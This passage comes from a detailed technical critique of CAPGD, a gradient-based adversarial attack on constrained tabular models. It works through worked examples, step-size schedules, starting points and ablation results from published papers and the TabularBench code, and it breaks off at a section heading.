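The attack takes three quarters of the move from (1, 1, 2.5) to the candidate and adds a quarter of the previous move, which was (0, 0, 0.5). The result is (1.237, 1.237, 2.418), at a distance of 0.536, and the second projection pulls it back to (1.221, 1.221, 2.390). Repair then sets s to 1.221 + 1.221 = 2.443 (from the unrounded values). The record is valid, but its distance from the original is now

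$$\sqrt{0.221^2+0.221^2+0.443^2}\approx 0.542$$

which is over the limit of 0.5.

In the third iteration, the equation holds again, so the gradient returns to (0, 0, 1). The step, projection, blend and second projection give (1.161, 1.161, 2.445), and repair then reduces s to 2.321.

| Point | a and b | s before repair | s after repair | Penalised loss | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
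| Original | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 2.5 | no repair | 2 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1.221 | 2.390 | 2.443 | 2.443 | 0.542 |
| Third | 1.161 | 2.445 | 2.321 | 2.321 | 0.393 |

In the third iteration, repair undid the gradient step and lowered the loss. The gradient affected only s, which repair then overwrote. The long step in s also used up the perturbation limit, so projection reduced a and b, and repair computed the new s from these smaller values. Another iteration lowers s to about 2.14.

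If the pseudocode had also repaired the first point, the attack would never have left the original record, because each step would have raised s and each repair would have set it back to 2. The example is extreme because its model uses only s. A real credit model also uses the loan amount, so part of the gradient acts on features that repair does not change. The part that acts on the instalment still has little direct effect, because the attack does not include the repair step when it computes the gradient. If it included that step, it would treat the loss in the example as a + b and raise both features from the start.

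Momentum carries the effect of repair into the next iteration, because the previous move is the difference between two stored positions, and each position is stored after any repair. In the second iteration, repair raised s by 0.053, and a quarter of this, 0.013, entered the third iteration's blend. The next repair overwrites s, so the main effect of the carried amount is to make the second projection shrink a and b slightly more. The carried amount falls to about 6% of the original move one iteration later and under 2% after that.

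For linear equations, repair can make momentum more useful. If two successive points both satisfy the equation, the move between them does too. Suppose an attack cuts a loan by 1,000 euros and repair lowers the instalment by 33.21. Momentum then cuts the loan by a further 250 euros and the instalment by a matching 8.30. The first point, however, has not gone through repair, so in the example the previous move is mismatched in both the second and the third iteration.

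### Repair and the perturbation limit

Simonetto and colleagues recognise that repair can push a record over the limit, and write that each iteration corrects the excess. In the pseudocode, however, the correction comes only in the next update, which projects its new point back inside the limit. By then the attack has already compared the repaired point with the best one so far and may have stored it. The attack does not project the stored point again before returning it.

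In the example, no point within the limit can replace the stored point. The stored point has a penalised loss of 2.443, while the highest penalised loss within the limit is 2.408, at (1.204, 1.204, 2.408). Under the paper's pseudocode for CAA, an attack succeeds only if the altered record is valid, misclassified and within the limit, so this run fails. It would fail even if the model changed its decision at s = 2.3. The third point would then be a success, but the attack would discard it in favour of the second.

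If the experiments on CAPGD alone used the same check, such outputs counted as failed attacks. The problem would then make CAPGD look weaker than it could be, but would not cast doubt on the reported successes.

The obvious remedy is to project last, as Simonetto and colleagues did with CPGD in 2021. This works for linear equations because L2 projection moves a record straight back towards the original, and every point between two records that satisfy a linear equation also satisfies it. In the example, projecting last would turn the second point into (1.204, 1.204, 2.408), the best possible result.

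A point halfway between two points that satisfy a non-linear equation can violate it. Suppose a feature is the number of records divided by the number of months. The original has 2 records over 10 months, or 0.2, and the altered version has 4 over 8, or 0.5. The midpoint has 3 records, 9 months and a ratio of 0.35, but 3 divided by 9 is about 0.33. The loan data has such equations, so an attack that projects last can break one, while an attack that repairs last can exceed the perturbation limit.

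The released code may deal with this by running the attack with a slightly smaller limit. TabularBench lists a "margin for epsilon" for CAPGD, with a default of 0.05. If the code subtracts the margin from the limit, the example runs with a limit of 0.45, and the second point ends up at a distance of 0.488, inside the true limit of 0.5. If the margin is 5% of the limit, the distance is 0.515, which is still too far. The default margin for CAA is 0.01, which is too small in the example under either interpretation.

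### What repair contributes

Simonetto and colleagues measured the effect of repair by running CAPGD without the repair at each iteration. Removing this step made a difference only on LCLD, the loan data. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

| Model, LCLD | Before the attack | CAPGD without repair at each iteration | Full CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 38.3 | 27.1 |
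| RLN | 68.3 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 17.9 | 2.6 |
| STG | 66.4 | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 30.4 | 6.3 |

Repair lowers robust accuracy by 12 percentage points on average and by 24 on TabNet. Both drops are far larger than the variation between random seeds, which is at most 0.9 points for these runs.

On URL and WiDS, the versions with and without repair are within 0.2 points of each other. URL's 14 relations are seven linear constraints, such as the one on hostname length, and seven "if this, then that" rules. If the linear constraints are all inequalities, a small difference is expected because repair has nothing to change. On CTU, CAPGD fails on every model with or without repair, so the comparison doesn't show whether repair helps.

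The ablation probably kept some repair. TabularBench has separate switches for repairing equations at each iteration and once at the end, and the description of the ablation mentions only the first. Robust accuracy also fell to 5.3% on RLN. Without any repair, it would have stayed near its starting value, because almost every altered loan application would have broken an equation.

The table therefore most likely compares repairing throughout the run with repairing only at the end. Late repair has a weakness because it changes the record after the attack has chosen it. In the worked example, repairing the first point turns it back into the original record. With repair at each iteration, the attack compares records that already satisfy the equations, so the stored loss is much closer to the returned record's loss.

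Repair at each iteration makes CAPGD miss a few records that it would otherwise flip. Simonetto and colleagues pooled the records flipped over five seeds by full CAPGD, by a version without repeated repair, or by both. Full CAPGD flipped 99% of these records, and the other version flipped 93%. Only the version without repeated repair flipped the remaining 1% or so, which is a slight exception to the paper's claim that no component ever hurts the attack.

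### The missing test of momentum

In the same ablation, Simonetto and colleagues removed the original starting point, the random starting point and the adaptive step size one at a time, but they never removed momentum. They kept α fixed at 0.75, the value they took from Croce and Hein, in the experiments. They still conclude that all of CAPGD's components are necessary. The thesis chapter on CAPGD contains the same ablation, and in the final chapter Simonetto lists momentum among the mechanisms whose benefits the work demonstrated. The evidence supports that conclusion for the other mechanisms but not for momentum.

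The code's design may explain the gap. TabularBench has a switch for each of the four components in the ablation, but none for momentum and no setting for α, so users have to edit the attack itself to test momentum.

Image experiments give only weak evidence about momentum in CAPGD. The 2024 paper credits CAPGD's momentum to Dong and colleagues, but the formula is Croce and Hein's, so Dong and colleagues' results on fooling unseen models do not apply to it. In Croce and Hein's comparisons, momentum helped PGD most when the steps were long, though not on every model. CAPGD also starts with long steps and has only ten iterations, so much of its run could fall in the range where momentum helped. But the image experiments did not include the penalties in CAPGD's loss, which can work against the model's loss, or its repairs, which become part of the previous moves that momentum uses.

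Setting α to 1 would remove momentum without changing anything else. In the worked example, the second point would then have an s of 2.632 instead of 2.443, and its distance from the original would be 0.775 instead of 0.542. Momentum keeps the point closer because the blend takes only three quarters of the increase in a and b. The blend also adds a quarter of the previous move, but this affects only s, which repair then overwrites. On tabular data, momentum might therefore help by limiting how far repair exceeds the perturbation limit. This effect could not appear in tests on images.

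## Step halving when the attack has only ten iterations

CAPGD keeps APGD's constants, including the first step of 2ε, the checkpoint fractions and the threshold ρ = 0.75, but not its iteration budget. Croce and Hein gave each APGD run in AutoAttack 100 iterations, and researchers still use that number. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), for example, ran 100 gradient steps in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. Simonetto and colleagues gave CAPGD only ten iterations. The halving rules count successful moves within a window, and at this budget most windows contain a single move.

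### Checkpoints and windows

Multiplying the checkpoint fractions by ten and rounding up gives the following schedule, with ε = 0.5 and therefore a first step of 1.0.

| Fraction | Times ten | Checkpoint | Moves in window | Step size if every checkpoint so far halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 2.2 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 0.41 | 4.1 | 5 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 0.57 | 5.7 | 6 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 1 | 1/16 |
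| 0.80 | 8.0 | 8 | 1 | 1/32 |
| 0.87 | 8.7 | 9 | 1 | no move left |
| 0.93 | 9.3 | 10 | 1 | never reached |

The last fraction, 0.99, also rounds up to 10 and adds no new checkpoint. The loop in the pseudocode ends at iteration 9, so the attack never runs the check at 10, and a halving at 9 comes after the final move. Only five halvings can affect a move, so the smallest usable step is 1/32 of the initial step, or ε/16, compared with ε/64 in a run of 100 iterations.

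The short run also makes a larger share of its moves at full step size. In the pseudocode, each check comes after the next move, so the check at iteration 3 comes after the fourth move. Four of the ten moves therefore use the full step, compared with 23 of 100 in a 100-iteration run.

### Why ρ stops mattering

Under Condition 1, the attack halves its step size if $r$, the number of moves in a window that raised the loss, is less than ρ times the window's length, $L$. With ρ = 0.75, the thresholds for windows of three, two and one moves are 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75. Since $r$ is a whole number, the attack keeps its step size only if every move in the window raised the loss.

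Other values of ρ give the same result. A single failure in a window of length $L$ leaves $L-1$ rises, which causes a halving if

$$L-1<\rho L,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \rho>1-\frac{1}{L}$$

A single failure meets Condition 1 in the three-move window if ρ > 2/3, in the two-move window if ρ > 1/2, and in a one-move window if ρ > 0. A window without failures never meets it as long as ρ is at most 1. Every value above 2/3 and up to 1 therefore produces an identical run. Values above 1/2 and up to 2/3 change only the first window, where one failure no longer meets the condition. With ρ = 0.75, a window must have at least four moves before it can include a failure without meeting the condition, and the first window reaches that length at a budget of 14 iterations.

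Simonetto and colleagues describe CAPGD as having no free parameter except the number of iterations. Leaving ρ untuned is harmless at ten iterations, but only because rounding has removed the tolerance for failed moves that ρ was supposed to set. In a run of 100 iterations, ρ allows five failed moves in the first window and at least one in every later window.

Losing this tolerance makes the first check much stricter. Suppose each move independently has a 90% chance of raising the loss. Condition 1 then leaves the full step in place at the first checkpoint in 98% of 100-iteration runs, but only 73% (0.9³) of ten-iteration runs.

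Late in the run, a single move is little evidence of whether a step size works. A step size that raises the loss on only half its moves passes a one-move window 50% of the time, but it would pass a six-move window, which requires at least five rises, only 11% of the time.

The order of operations in the pseudocode delays each check by one move. The check at iteration 5 comes after the sixth move but covers only the fourth and fifth. If it halves the step from 0.5 to 0.25, the seventh move uses 0.25. The check at iteration 6 then covers the sixth move, which still used 0.5. If that move failed, the attack halves the step again, to 0.125, without evaluating any move of length 0.25. The same delay affects one move in a window of six or more in APGD, but it affects the only move in each of CAPGD's later windows.

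### A full run

The following run uses invented losses and starts from a penalised loss of 1.0.

| Move | Step size | Loss after the move | Check carried out after the move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.60 | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 2.10 | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | 1.40 | – | – |
| 4 | 1 | 1.50 | Iteration 3: two of moves 1–3 raised the loss | Halve |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1.70 | – | – |
| 6 | 1/2 | 1.90 | Iteration 5: moves 4 and 5 both raised it | Keep |
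| 7 | 1/2 | 2.00 | Iteration 6: move 6 raised it, but the best loss is still 2.10 | Halve |
| 8 | 1/4 | 2.20 | Iteration 7: move 7 raised it | Keep |
| 9 | 1/4 | 2.15 | Iteration 8: move 8 raised it to a new best | Keep |
| 10 | 1/4 | 2.30 | Iteration 9: move 9 lowered it | Halve, too late to matter |

Condition 2 causes the halving at iteration 6 because the previous check kept the step and the best loss has not improved since then. At iteration 7, the best loss is still 2.10, but Condition 2 cannot apply because the attack has just halved its step.

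The halving at iteration 6 is questionable, since the loss had risen steadily since it fell on move 3. It happens because, in CAPGD's pseudocode, the attack does not return to the best point after a halving, so the loss has to climb back from 1.50. If the attack did return, any unbroken series of rises would start at the best loss and exceed it on the first move. At ten iterations, Condition 2 would then never cause a halving by itself.

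### The wording error in Condition 1

The run above follows the formula for Condition 1 in the 2024 paper, which agrees with APGD's. The sentence that introduces the formula reverses the condition. Simonetto and colleagues write that the condition holds, and so the step is halved, if the loss rose on at least a fraction ρ of the moves, whereas Croce and Hein write that the attack keeps its step in that case.

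Someone who implemented the sentence instead of the formula would get nearly the opposite attack. In the example, that attack would keep the full step at iteration 3, after a failure, and halve it at iteration 5, after two successes. The error is clearly in the wording, because according to the same paragraph, the attack keeps its step while the loss grows and otherwise halves it. Simonetto repeated the sentence in the thesis, again beside the correct formula.

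The description of Condition 2 is also imprecise. It compares the current loss with the loss at the last checkpoint, whereas the formula compares the best losses found up to each checkpoint. At iteration 6 of the example, the current loss had risen from 1.70 to 1.90, so the attack would keep its step size under the description but halve it under the formula.

### What the tests measure under constraints

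In an image attack, a fall in the loss is reasonable evidence that the step was too long, because a short enough step along an accurate gradient raises the loss. CAPGD compares penalised losses after repair, so a move can also fail because a penalty grew or because repair undid the move. Condition 1 does not distinguish between these causes. It also requires a strict rise, so a move that leaves the record unchanged counts as a failure.

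The worked example with the rule s = a + b shows what repair can do. Continuing that run to ten moves gives these penalised losses, starting with the original record:

2, 2, 2.443, 2.321, 2.140, 2.071, 2.047, 2.041, 2.039, 2.039, 2.039

The loss rises only on the second move and falls on every later one, although the last falls are too small to show at three decimals. Every check therefore halves the step, which shrinks to 1/32. No step length would have raised the loss from the third move onwards, because repair undoes every gradient step, but shorter steps make the loss fall less. From the seventh move, the step is too short to reach the perturbation limit, so projection stops shrinking a and b, and the loss nearly levels off.

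#### When the penalty dwarfs the model's loss

All four datasets have two classes, so a model changes its decision when the probability of the correct label drops to one half, where the cross-entropy loss is 0.69. The penalties in the 2024 paper's examples use the features' own units, so a loan term that is one month off adds a penalty of 1. A small violation can therefore outweigh all the loss the attack needs to gain.

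The halving tests then depend almost entirely on the penalty. Suppose a move raises the model's loss from 0.2 to 0.9, enough to change the decision, while the total penalty grows from 100 to 101. The penalised loss falls from −99.8 to −100.1, so the move counts as a failure. The reverse move would count as a success, although it undoes the misclassification.

Equations that repair skips make this worse, and it skips both of CTU's equations. According to Simonetto's thesis, each requires two sums of features to be equal because both represent the total number of packets sent, or received.

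Let u measure how far a record is from satisfying such an equation, with u = 0 for the original. Assume that the penalty is steep enough to decide every comparison, and that the first move, which follows the model's gradient, goes entirely in the direction that breaks the equation. Every later move then tries to bring u back to zero. With ε = 0.5, the update rule gives:

| Move | Step size | u after the move | Did the penalised loss rise? |
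|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | No |
| 2 | 1 | −0.125 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.188 | No |
| 4 | 1 | −0.250 | No |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0.016 | Yes |
| 6 | 1/2 | −0.293 | No |
| 7 | 1/4 | −0.183 | Yes |
| 8 | 1/8 | −0.061 | Yes |
| 9 | 1/8 | 0.063 | No |
| 10 | 1/16 | 0.047 | Yes |

Halving helps here because the attack keeps overshooting zero, and shorter steps make the later swings smaller. But the attack spends its run restoring validity, and the tests don't measure how close the model is to a mistake.

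The run also returns the original record unaltered, because the original has no penalty and therefore a higher penalised loss than every point in the table. TabularBench supports a tolerance for near-equality in the final check, but this would not help because the attack discards the near miss at move 5. A run from a random starting point would usually begin with the equation already broken. It could return a point with a smaller violation, but that point would still fail an exact check.

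This may explain CAPGD's complete failure on CTU. Simonetto tested the role of the constraints by enforcing only some of them. Robust accuracy was 95.3% with only the 324 rules that order traffic statistics, 84.5% with half of those rules, and 43.0% with a tenth of them. The number of penalties matters, but the experiment does not show how much of the harm comes from distorting the halving tests and how much from misdirecting the gradient.

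#### When a feature's grid is coarser than the step

Suppose 36 features are counts from 0 to 10, so one unit is 0.1 after scaling, and the model's gradient is equal for all of them. The full step would change each scaled count by 0.167, but projection cuts this to 0.083, or 0.83 of a unit. If the attack rounds towards the original values after every move, all 36 counts return to their starting values.

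The loss has not changed, so the move counts as a failure. The next move has the same direction and fails too. The attack goes through all five halvings, and each one makes the moves smaller and the next grid point harder to reach. A successful record may well exist within the limit, since raising 25 of the counts by one unit each uses exactly the permitted distance of 0.5. To find it, the attack would have to concentrate its move on fewer features, and changing the step size can't do that.

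Rounding also erases short steps away from the original value but can turn equally short steps back into a change of a full unit. If a count was originally 3 and the attack has raised it to 5, an increase of 0.9 gives 5.9, which rounds back to 5, while a decrease of 0.1 gives 4.9, which rounds to 4. As the step size shrinks, this pulls whole-number features towards their original values.

If the attack rounds only at the end, the halving tests use the fractional counts. The first move raises the loss if the gradient is accurate, and the tests may keep the full step. Final rounding then removes the entire gain in this example. The output record is the same, although the tests gave the opposite result.

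### The schedule in the released code

TabularBench's *Attacks*, the reference page for the released code, lists ten steps and ρ = 0.75 as CAPGD's defaults but does not give the checkpoint formula. It says the attacks follow the structure of Torchattacks, a software library that includes APGD for images. The CAPGD and APGD classes share most of their settings, and CAPGD's default perturbation limit is 8/255, a value that comes from images with 256 brightness levels. CAPGD's code therefore probably began as an adaptation of the APGD code in Torchattacks, which also runs for ten steps by default.

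Torchattacks computes window lengths directly and rounds them down, with a minimum of one. For a ten-iteration attack, the first window is 2 iterations (from 2.2), the minimum is 1 (from 0.6), and each window is 1 shorter than the last (from 0.3). The *apgd eval* script on Hugging Face uses the same rounding. The resulting schedule differs considerably from the published one.

| | Published formula | Torchattacks |
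|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Moves in each window | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Moves guaranteed at full step size | 4 | 2 |
| Halvings that can affect a move | 5 | 8 |
| Smallest step, ε = 0.5 | 1/32 | 1/256 |

If CAPGD kept this rounding, its exploration phase could end after two moves instead of four. With 100 iterations, both methods give the same windows, so standard tests of APGD would not have shown the difference.

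Torchattacks also evaluates each move immediately, without the delay in the pseudocode. ρ still has almost no influence. The code halves the step if the number of rises is less than *or equal to* ρ times the window length, so every ρ with 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1 gives the same result at ten steps. At ρ = 1, it would halve the step at every check.

Eight halvings in a row are unlikely, because Torchattacks returns to the best point after each one but compares the next step's loss with the loss at the point it just left. A short step from the best point will usually give a higher loss than the point it left, and so pass Condition 1, even if that loss is slightly below the best.

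At the first check, Torchattacks decides whether the first move raised the loss by comparing the loss after that move with a placeholder of zero instead of the loss at the starting point. This flaw could matter more for tabular data than for images. Cross-entropy is positive, so on images the first move practically always counts as a rise. A penalised loss subtracts constraint penalties from the model's loss, so it is negative whenever the penalties are larger. If CAPGD inherited this comparison, a large enough constraint violation on the first move would halve the step at the first check, even if the second move raised the loss.

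## Starting points and restarts in CAPGD

In work on these attacks, "restart" can refer to three operations. A random restart repeats the whole attack from a new random point. The second operation is CAPGD's pair of runs, one from the original record and one from a random point within the perturbation limit. The third, the best-point restart, happens inside a run, when the attack halves its step size and returns to the point with the highest loss so far. TabularBench has separate settings for the three.

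| Operation | What carries over from earlier moves | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random restart | Nothing | n_restarts | 1 |
| Run from the original record | Nothing | init_start | On |
| Run from a random point | Nothing | random_start | On |
| Best-point restart | The best point and the halved step size | best_restart | On |

With n_restarts set to 1, the attack runs once. Torchattacks has the same setting with the same default, and Simonetto and colleagues describe that library's defaults in their 2023 preprint as "a single start". CAPGD therefore made one run per record in 2023 and two in 2024. The 2023 starting point was probably random, because the results differ between seeds and Torchattacks uses its seed to choose the starting point.

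Random restarts help because an attack that fails from one point may succeed from another. If a run from a random point flips a given record with probability $q$, and the runs are independent, then $R$ runs flip it with probability

$$1-(1-q)^R$$

If each run succeeds independently with probability $q=0.3$, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with two runs and 83% with five. Constraints lower $q$ because a run must end at a record that is both valid and misclassified.

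### Why CAPGD uses two starting points

The original record comes from a real loan, web address or patient, so it satisfies every relation. Its penalty is zero, so the first gradient depends only on the model. But the run from the original has no random element, so if it ends at an invalid record, repeating it will give the same result.

A random point almost always breaks any equation between features. For example, one of the loan data equations listed in Simonetto's thesis sets a ratio feature equal to open accounts divided by total accounts. An applicant with 8 open accounts out of 10 has a ratio of 0.8. A random point nearby might have 7.4 open accounts, 10.6 in total and a ratio of 0.83, but the equation requires 0.70. The equation holds only if the random ratio exactly matches the quotient of the other two values. Inequalities are easier to satisfy by chance, but satisfying many at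 once is hard. If the original record is exactly at the limit of 20 inequalities, and a random change independently breaks each one half the time, only about one random point in a million satisfies them all.

Simonetto and colleagues nevertheless add the random start to reduce the risk that the attack immediately gets stuck in a region that contains only invalid records. This can happen even when the original record is valid, because the first step is long enough to reach the perturbation limit. There, the attack may reach a local maximum of the penalised loss where the model's loss is high enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule. A run that starts elsewhere may reach a different maximum.

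The earlier example with the rule s = a + b shows how much the start can matter. The original record is (1, 1, 2), the limit is 0.5 and the model's loss is s. Suppose the model changes its decision at s = 2.2. The run from the original fails because its stored record has s = 2.443 and repair pushes that record over the limit. Another run starts from the random point (1.2, 1.1, 1.9), where a + b exceeds s by 0.4.

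| Point | a | b | s after any repair | Penalised loss | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 1.200 | 1.100 | 1.900 | 1.500 | 0.245 |
| First | 0.871 | 0.809 | 2.444 | 1.680 | 0.500 |
| Second | 1.128 | 1.096 | 2.225 | 2.225 | 0.276 |
| Third | 1.135 | 1.125 | 2.260 | 2.260 | 0.319 |
| Fourth | 1.075 | 1.075 | 2.151 | 2.151 | 0.185 |

The loss keeps falling after the fourth point, so the attack returns the third, which is valid, misclassified and within the limit. The random start succeeds because repair never pushes the record over the limit along its path. It does not lead to a higher loss than the run from the original. Other random starts would take different paths, and some would fail.

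A random start loses much of its influence after the first move. With many features, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so if all 63 features of the URL data can change, half of all uniformly random starts use at least 98.9% of the permitted distance. Their direction is also almost at right angles to the gradient. The first step has length 1, twice the limit, so projection shrinks the result by a factor of about 2.2 and reduces the random offset from 0.5 to about 0.22. If the gradient pointed the same way everywhere, both runs would reach nearly the same record after a few more moves. A random start can therefore help much only where the gradient changes direction within the perturbation limit, as it does when a rule switches from satisfied to broken.

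### What the ablation found

Simonetto and colleagues (2024) ran CAPGD with only the random start and with only the original start. On CTU, the attack fails with either start alone. For the other three datasets, the table shows the increase in robust accuracy over the full attack, averaged over the five models, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Without the original start | Without the random start |
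|---|---|---|
| URL | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| LCLD | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| WiDS | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| All 15 pairs of dataset and model | 6.0 | 3.8 |

The original start looks more valuable, but one dataset-model pair, LCLD with TabNet, accounts for most of the difference. Its robust accuracy is 6.3% with both starts, 10.8% with only the original and 33.1% with only the random one. Without this pair, the averages are 4.5 points for the original start and 3.8 for the random one. The original is still the better single start on ten of the 15 pairs, including all five WiDS models. The random start is better on four, two of them by only 0.2 points, and the two starts tie on LCLD with TabTransformer.

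It is unclear why the gap on TabNet is so large. On LCLD, removing the repair step from each iteration also weakened the attack most against TabNet, so attacks on this model may need records that satisfy the loan equations from early on, which a random start does not provide.

The random start helps most on LCLD with TabTransformer. The model's accuracy is 69.5% before the attack. Robust accuracy is 38.0% with either start alone and 27.1% with both, so each start alone flips 31.5% of all records and the two together flip 42.4%. If the full attack succeeds whenever either run does, 20.6% of records flip from both starts, and each start flips a further 10.9% that the other does not.

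### A better start or a second attempt

Each ablated version makes one run of ten iterations, whereas full CAPGD makes two, so removing a start also removes an attempt. The results show that two runs beat one, but not whether starting the second run from the original record is better than starting it from another random point. CPGD also makes a single run, so CAPGD gets twice as many iterations in the published comparison.

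The paper's pooled results over five seeds, which also covered the repair step, suggest that the number of attempts matters a good deal. The table compares them with single-seed averages calculated from the robust accuracies on the 15 pairs.

| Version | One seed: records flipped, relative to full CAPGD | Five seeds pooled: share of all records that this version or full CAPGD flipped |
|---|---|---|
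| Original start only | 92% | 87% |
| Random start only | 87% | 98% |

The order reverses because the seed changes only the random point. Five seeds give the random-only version five different attempts, while the original-only version repeats the same run five times, so its robust accuracy does not vary between seeds on any model. The two columns weight the datasets differently, so their exact values are not comparable, but the reversal is probably too large to be explained by this. With five random starts, the attack finds nearly everything that full CAPGD finds, so few records need the original as a starting point. This takes 50 iterations per record, compared with 20 for one seed of the full attack.

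A fair test would compare two versions with two runs each. One would start from the original record and a random point, as CAPGD does now, and the other from two random points. If the first version flipped the model's prediction on more records, the original would be the better start, since both versions had the same number of attempts. TabularBench appears to allow this test without new code if the original start is switched off and n_restarts is set to 2.

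Testing the random start requires a different control, because a second run from the original would reproduce the first. The natural comparison is a single run of 20 iterations from the original, which matches the total for CAPGD's two runs but also lengthens the windows between checkpoints. This comparison would show whether a tester should use ten extra iterations for a new start or a longer run.

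### The best-point restart in each version

The best-point restart is in the 2023 description of CAPGD but missing from the 2024 one.

| Source | After halving the step size |
|---|---|
| 2023 preprint | Returns to the point with the highest loss |
| 2024 paper, pseudocode and explanation | Continues from the current point |
| Simonetto's thesis, pseudocode | Continues from the current point |
| TabularBench, default settings | Probably returns to the best point |

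Apart from the missing return, the penalised loss and the repair step, the 2024 pseudocode follows Croce and Hein's almost line by line. The paper gives no reason for the omission, which could be deliberate or a copying error.

The code is better evidence of what the experiments did. Simonetto's thesis cites the TabularBench repository as the source of the code for reproducing them, and best_restart is on by default there. The setting's one-line description does not define the term, but the name fits the best-point restart, and other settings cover the starting points. The experiments therefore probably used the best-point restart, unless the group changed the default. Anyone who implements CAPGD from the published pseudocode may get a different attack.

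No published experiment isolates the effect of returning to the best point. The version without adaptive steps never halves its step size and therefore never returns to the best point, so that ablation measures the combined effect of both mechanisms.

CAPGD returns the best solution it found because it stores that point, whereas CPGD can discard an intermediate solution better than the one it returns. The 2023 preprint attributes this benefit directly to this restart, but the 2024 pseudocode still stores and returns the best point even though the run never goes back to it.

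#### What the attack loses without it

In the s = a + b example, the run that starts from the original record has dropped from its best penalised loss of 2.443 to 2.140 by the time the step size is first halved. If the attack went back to its best point, the next move would end at 2.28 instead of 2.07.

An attack that is far from its best point near the end of the run may also be unable to return to it, because the steps are too short. If every checkpoint halves the step size, the last four steps have a total length of only 0.47. Momentum can add a little to this, but the region within the limit is 1.0 across.

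Under constraints, the return can also do harm. When penalties are large, the original record may keep the highest penalised loss throughout the run, as in the earlier example of an equation that repair skips. Each time the step size is halved, the attack would then go back to the original record and lose any progress towards misclassification. This cannot happen in an image attack without penalties, because a point the model misclassifies more strongly always has a higher loss. The return is useful only if records with a higher penalised loss are better places to search around.

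### The highest penalised loss and actual success

In the 2024 pseudocode, CAA checks only the record that CAPGD returns to see whether it is valid, misclassified and within the limit. CAPGD chooses that record by penalised loss alone, so it can reach a record that meets all three conditions and then discard it. The following numbers are invented.

| Record | Model's loss | Penalty | Penalised loss | Valid | Misclassified |
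|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| After move 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| After move 6 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.10 | No | Yes |

The attack fails because it returns the invalid record from move 6, although the record from move 3 would have passed. With the best-point restart, the attack would also go back to the invalid record the next time it halves the step size.

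This mistake can happen only when the returned record is invalid or over the limit. A valid record has no penalty, so the model misclassifies it whenever its penalised loss exceeds 0.69. If the attack visited any valid misclassified record, the best penalised loss must be above 0.69, so the model also misclassifies the returned record if it is valid.

An invalid record is most likely to rank first when the rule it breaks is measured in small units. A ratio that is off by 0.05 adds only 0.05 to the penalty, which a slight gain in the model's loss can outweigh. On the loan data, repair prevents this for the ratios defined by equations, which may be part of why it helps so much there.

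A simple remedy would be to apply the success test after every move and keep any record that passes. This would add little computation, because the attack already runs the model and computes the penalties at each point. The released code may do something similar. TabularBench directs developers of new attacks to its objective calculator for measuring success under the constraints, and to CAPGD as a complete example, but does not specify when CAPGD makes this check.

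The same issue arises when CAPGD chooses between the results of its two runs, and the 2024 paper gives no rule for this choice. Choosing the higher penalised loss could replace a valid success from one run with an invalid record from the other. This seems to happen rarely, since in the pooled results full CAPGD flipped practically every record that the original-only version did. The random-only version flipped some records that full CAPGD missed, about 1% of the combined pool, perhaps because the two versions drew different random points.

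## How much adaptive steps raise the success rate

On the phishing data, CAPGD cut TabTransformer's robust accuracy to 10.9%, while CPGD left it at 91.9%. This gap of 81 percentage points is the largest that Simonetto and colleagues (2024) report between CAPGD and earlier gradient attacks. The adaptive step size accounts for only part of it, because CAPGD also adds momentum, repairs examples using a list of constraints, stores the best point and runs a second time from a random start.

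### CAPGD against CPGD

The headline gap is the largest of 20. The table shows robust accuracy (%) for eight of the dataset-model pairs.

| Dataset and model | Before the attack | CPGD | CAPGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 81.0 |
| URL, TabNet | 93.4 | 88.5 | 19.3 | 69.2 |
| URL, STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 20.7 |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 68.1 |
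| LCLD, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 10.9 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 65.8 |
| WiDS, RLN | 77.5 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 15.5 |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0 |

Outside CTU, the gap averages 44.9 points: 57.1 on URL, 49.4 on LCLD and 28.2 on WiDS. On CTU it is zero for every model, which brings the average over all 20 pairs down to 33.7.

The 81 points are a difference in robust accuracy, although they are described in the paper's introduction as a gain in success rate. CPGD flipped 1.8% of the phishing records that TabTransformer had classified correctly, and CAPGD flipped 88.4%, so the success rate rose by 86.5 points.

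The gaps are large mainly because CPGD hardly works in these experiments. Outside CTU, it lowers robust accuracy by an average of 1.0 point, compared with 45.9 points for CAPGD, and it has no measurable effect on LCLD. Part of the gap may therefore come from a weak baseline, since CPGD's preset steps shrink very quickly in a ten-iteration run.

MOEVA, the evolutionary search, is harder to beat than CPGD. CAPGD reached a lower robust accuracy than MOEVA on 10 of the 15 pairs outside CTU, including all five WiDS models. It took 1 to 8 seconds per pair, while MOEVA took 48 to 165. CAPGD is therefore a strong attack on these three datasets, not just an improvement on CPGD.

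Simonetto and colleagues also checked which records each gradient attack flipped, pooling five seeds and summing the counts across all datasets and models. They included LowProFool, a 2019 gradient attack on tabular data that ignores relations between features. CAPGD flipped all 132 records that CPGD flipped, all 3 that LowProFool flipped, and 6,597 that neither flipped. Pooling seeds favours CAPGD a little, since CPGD has no random start that could change with the seed.

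### Removing only the adaptive step

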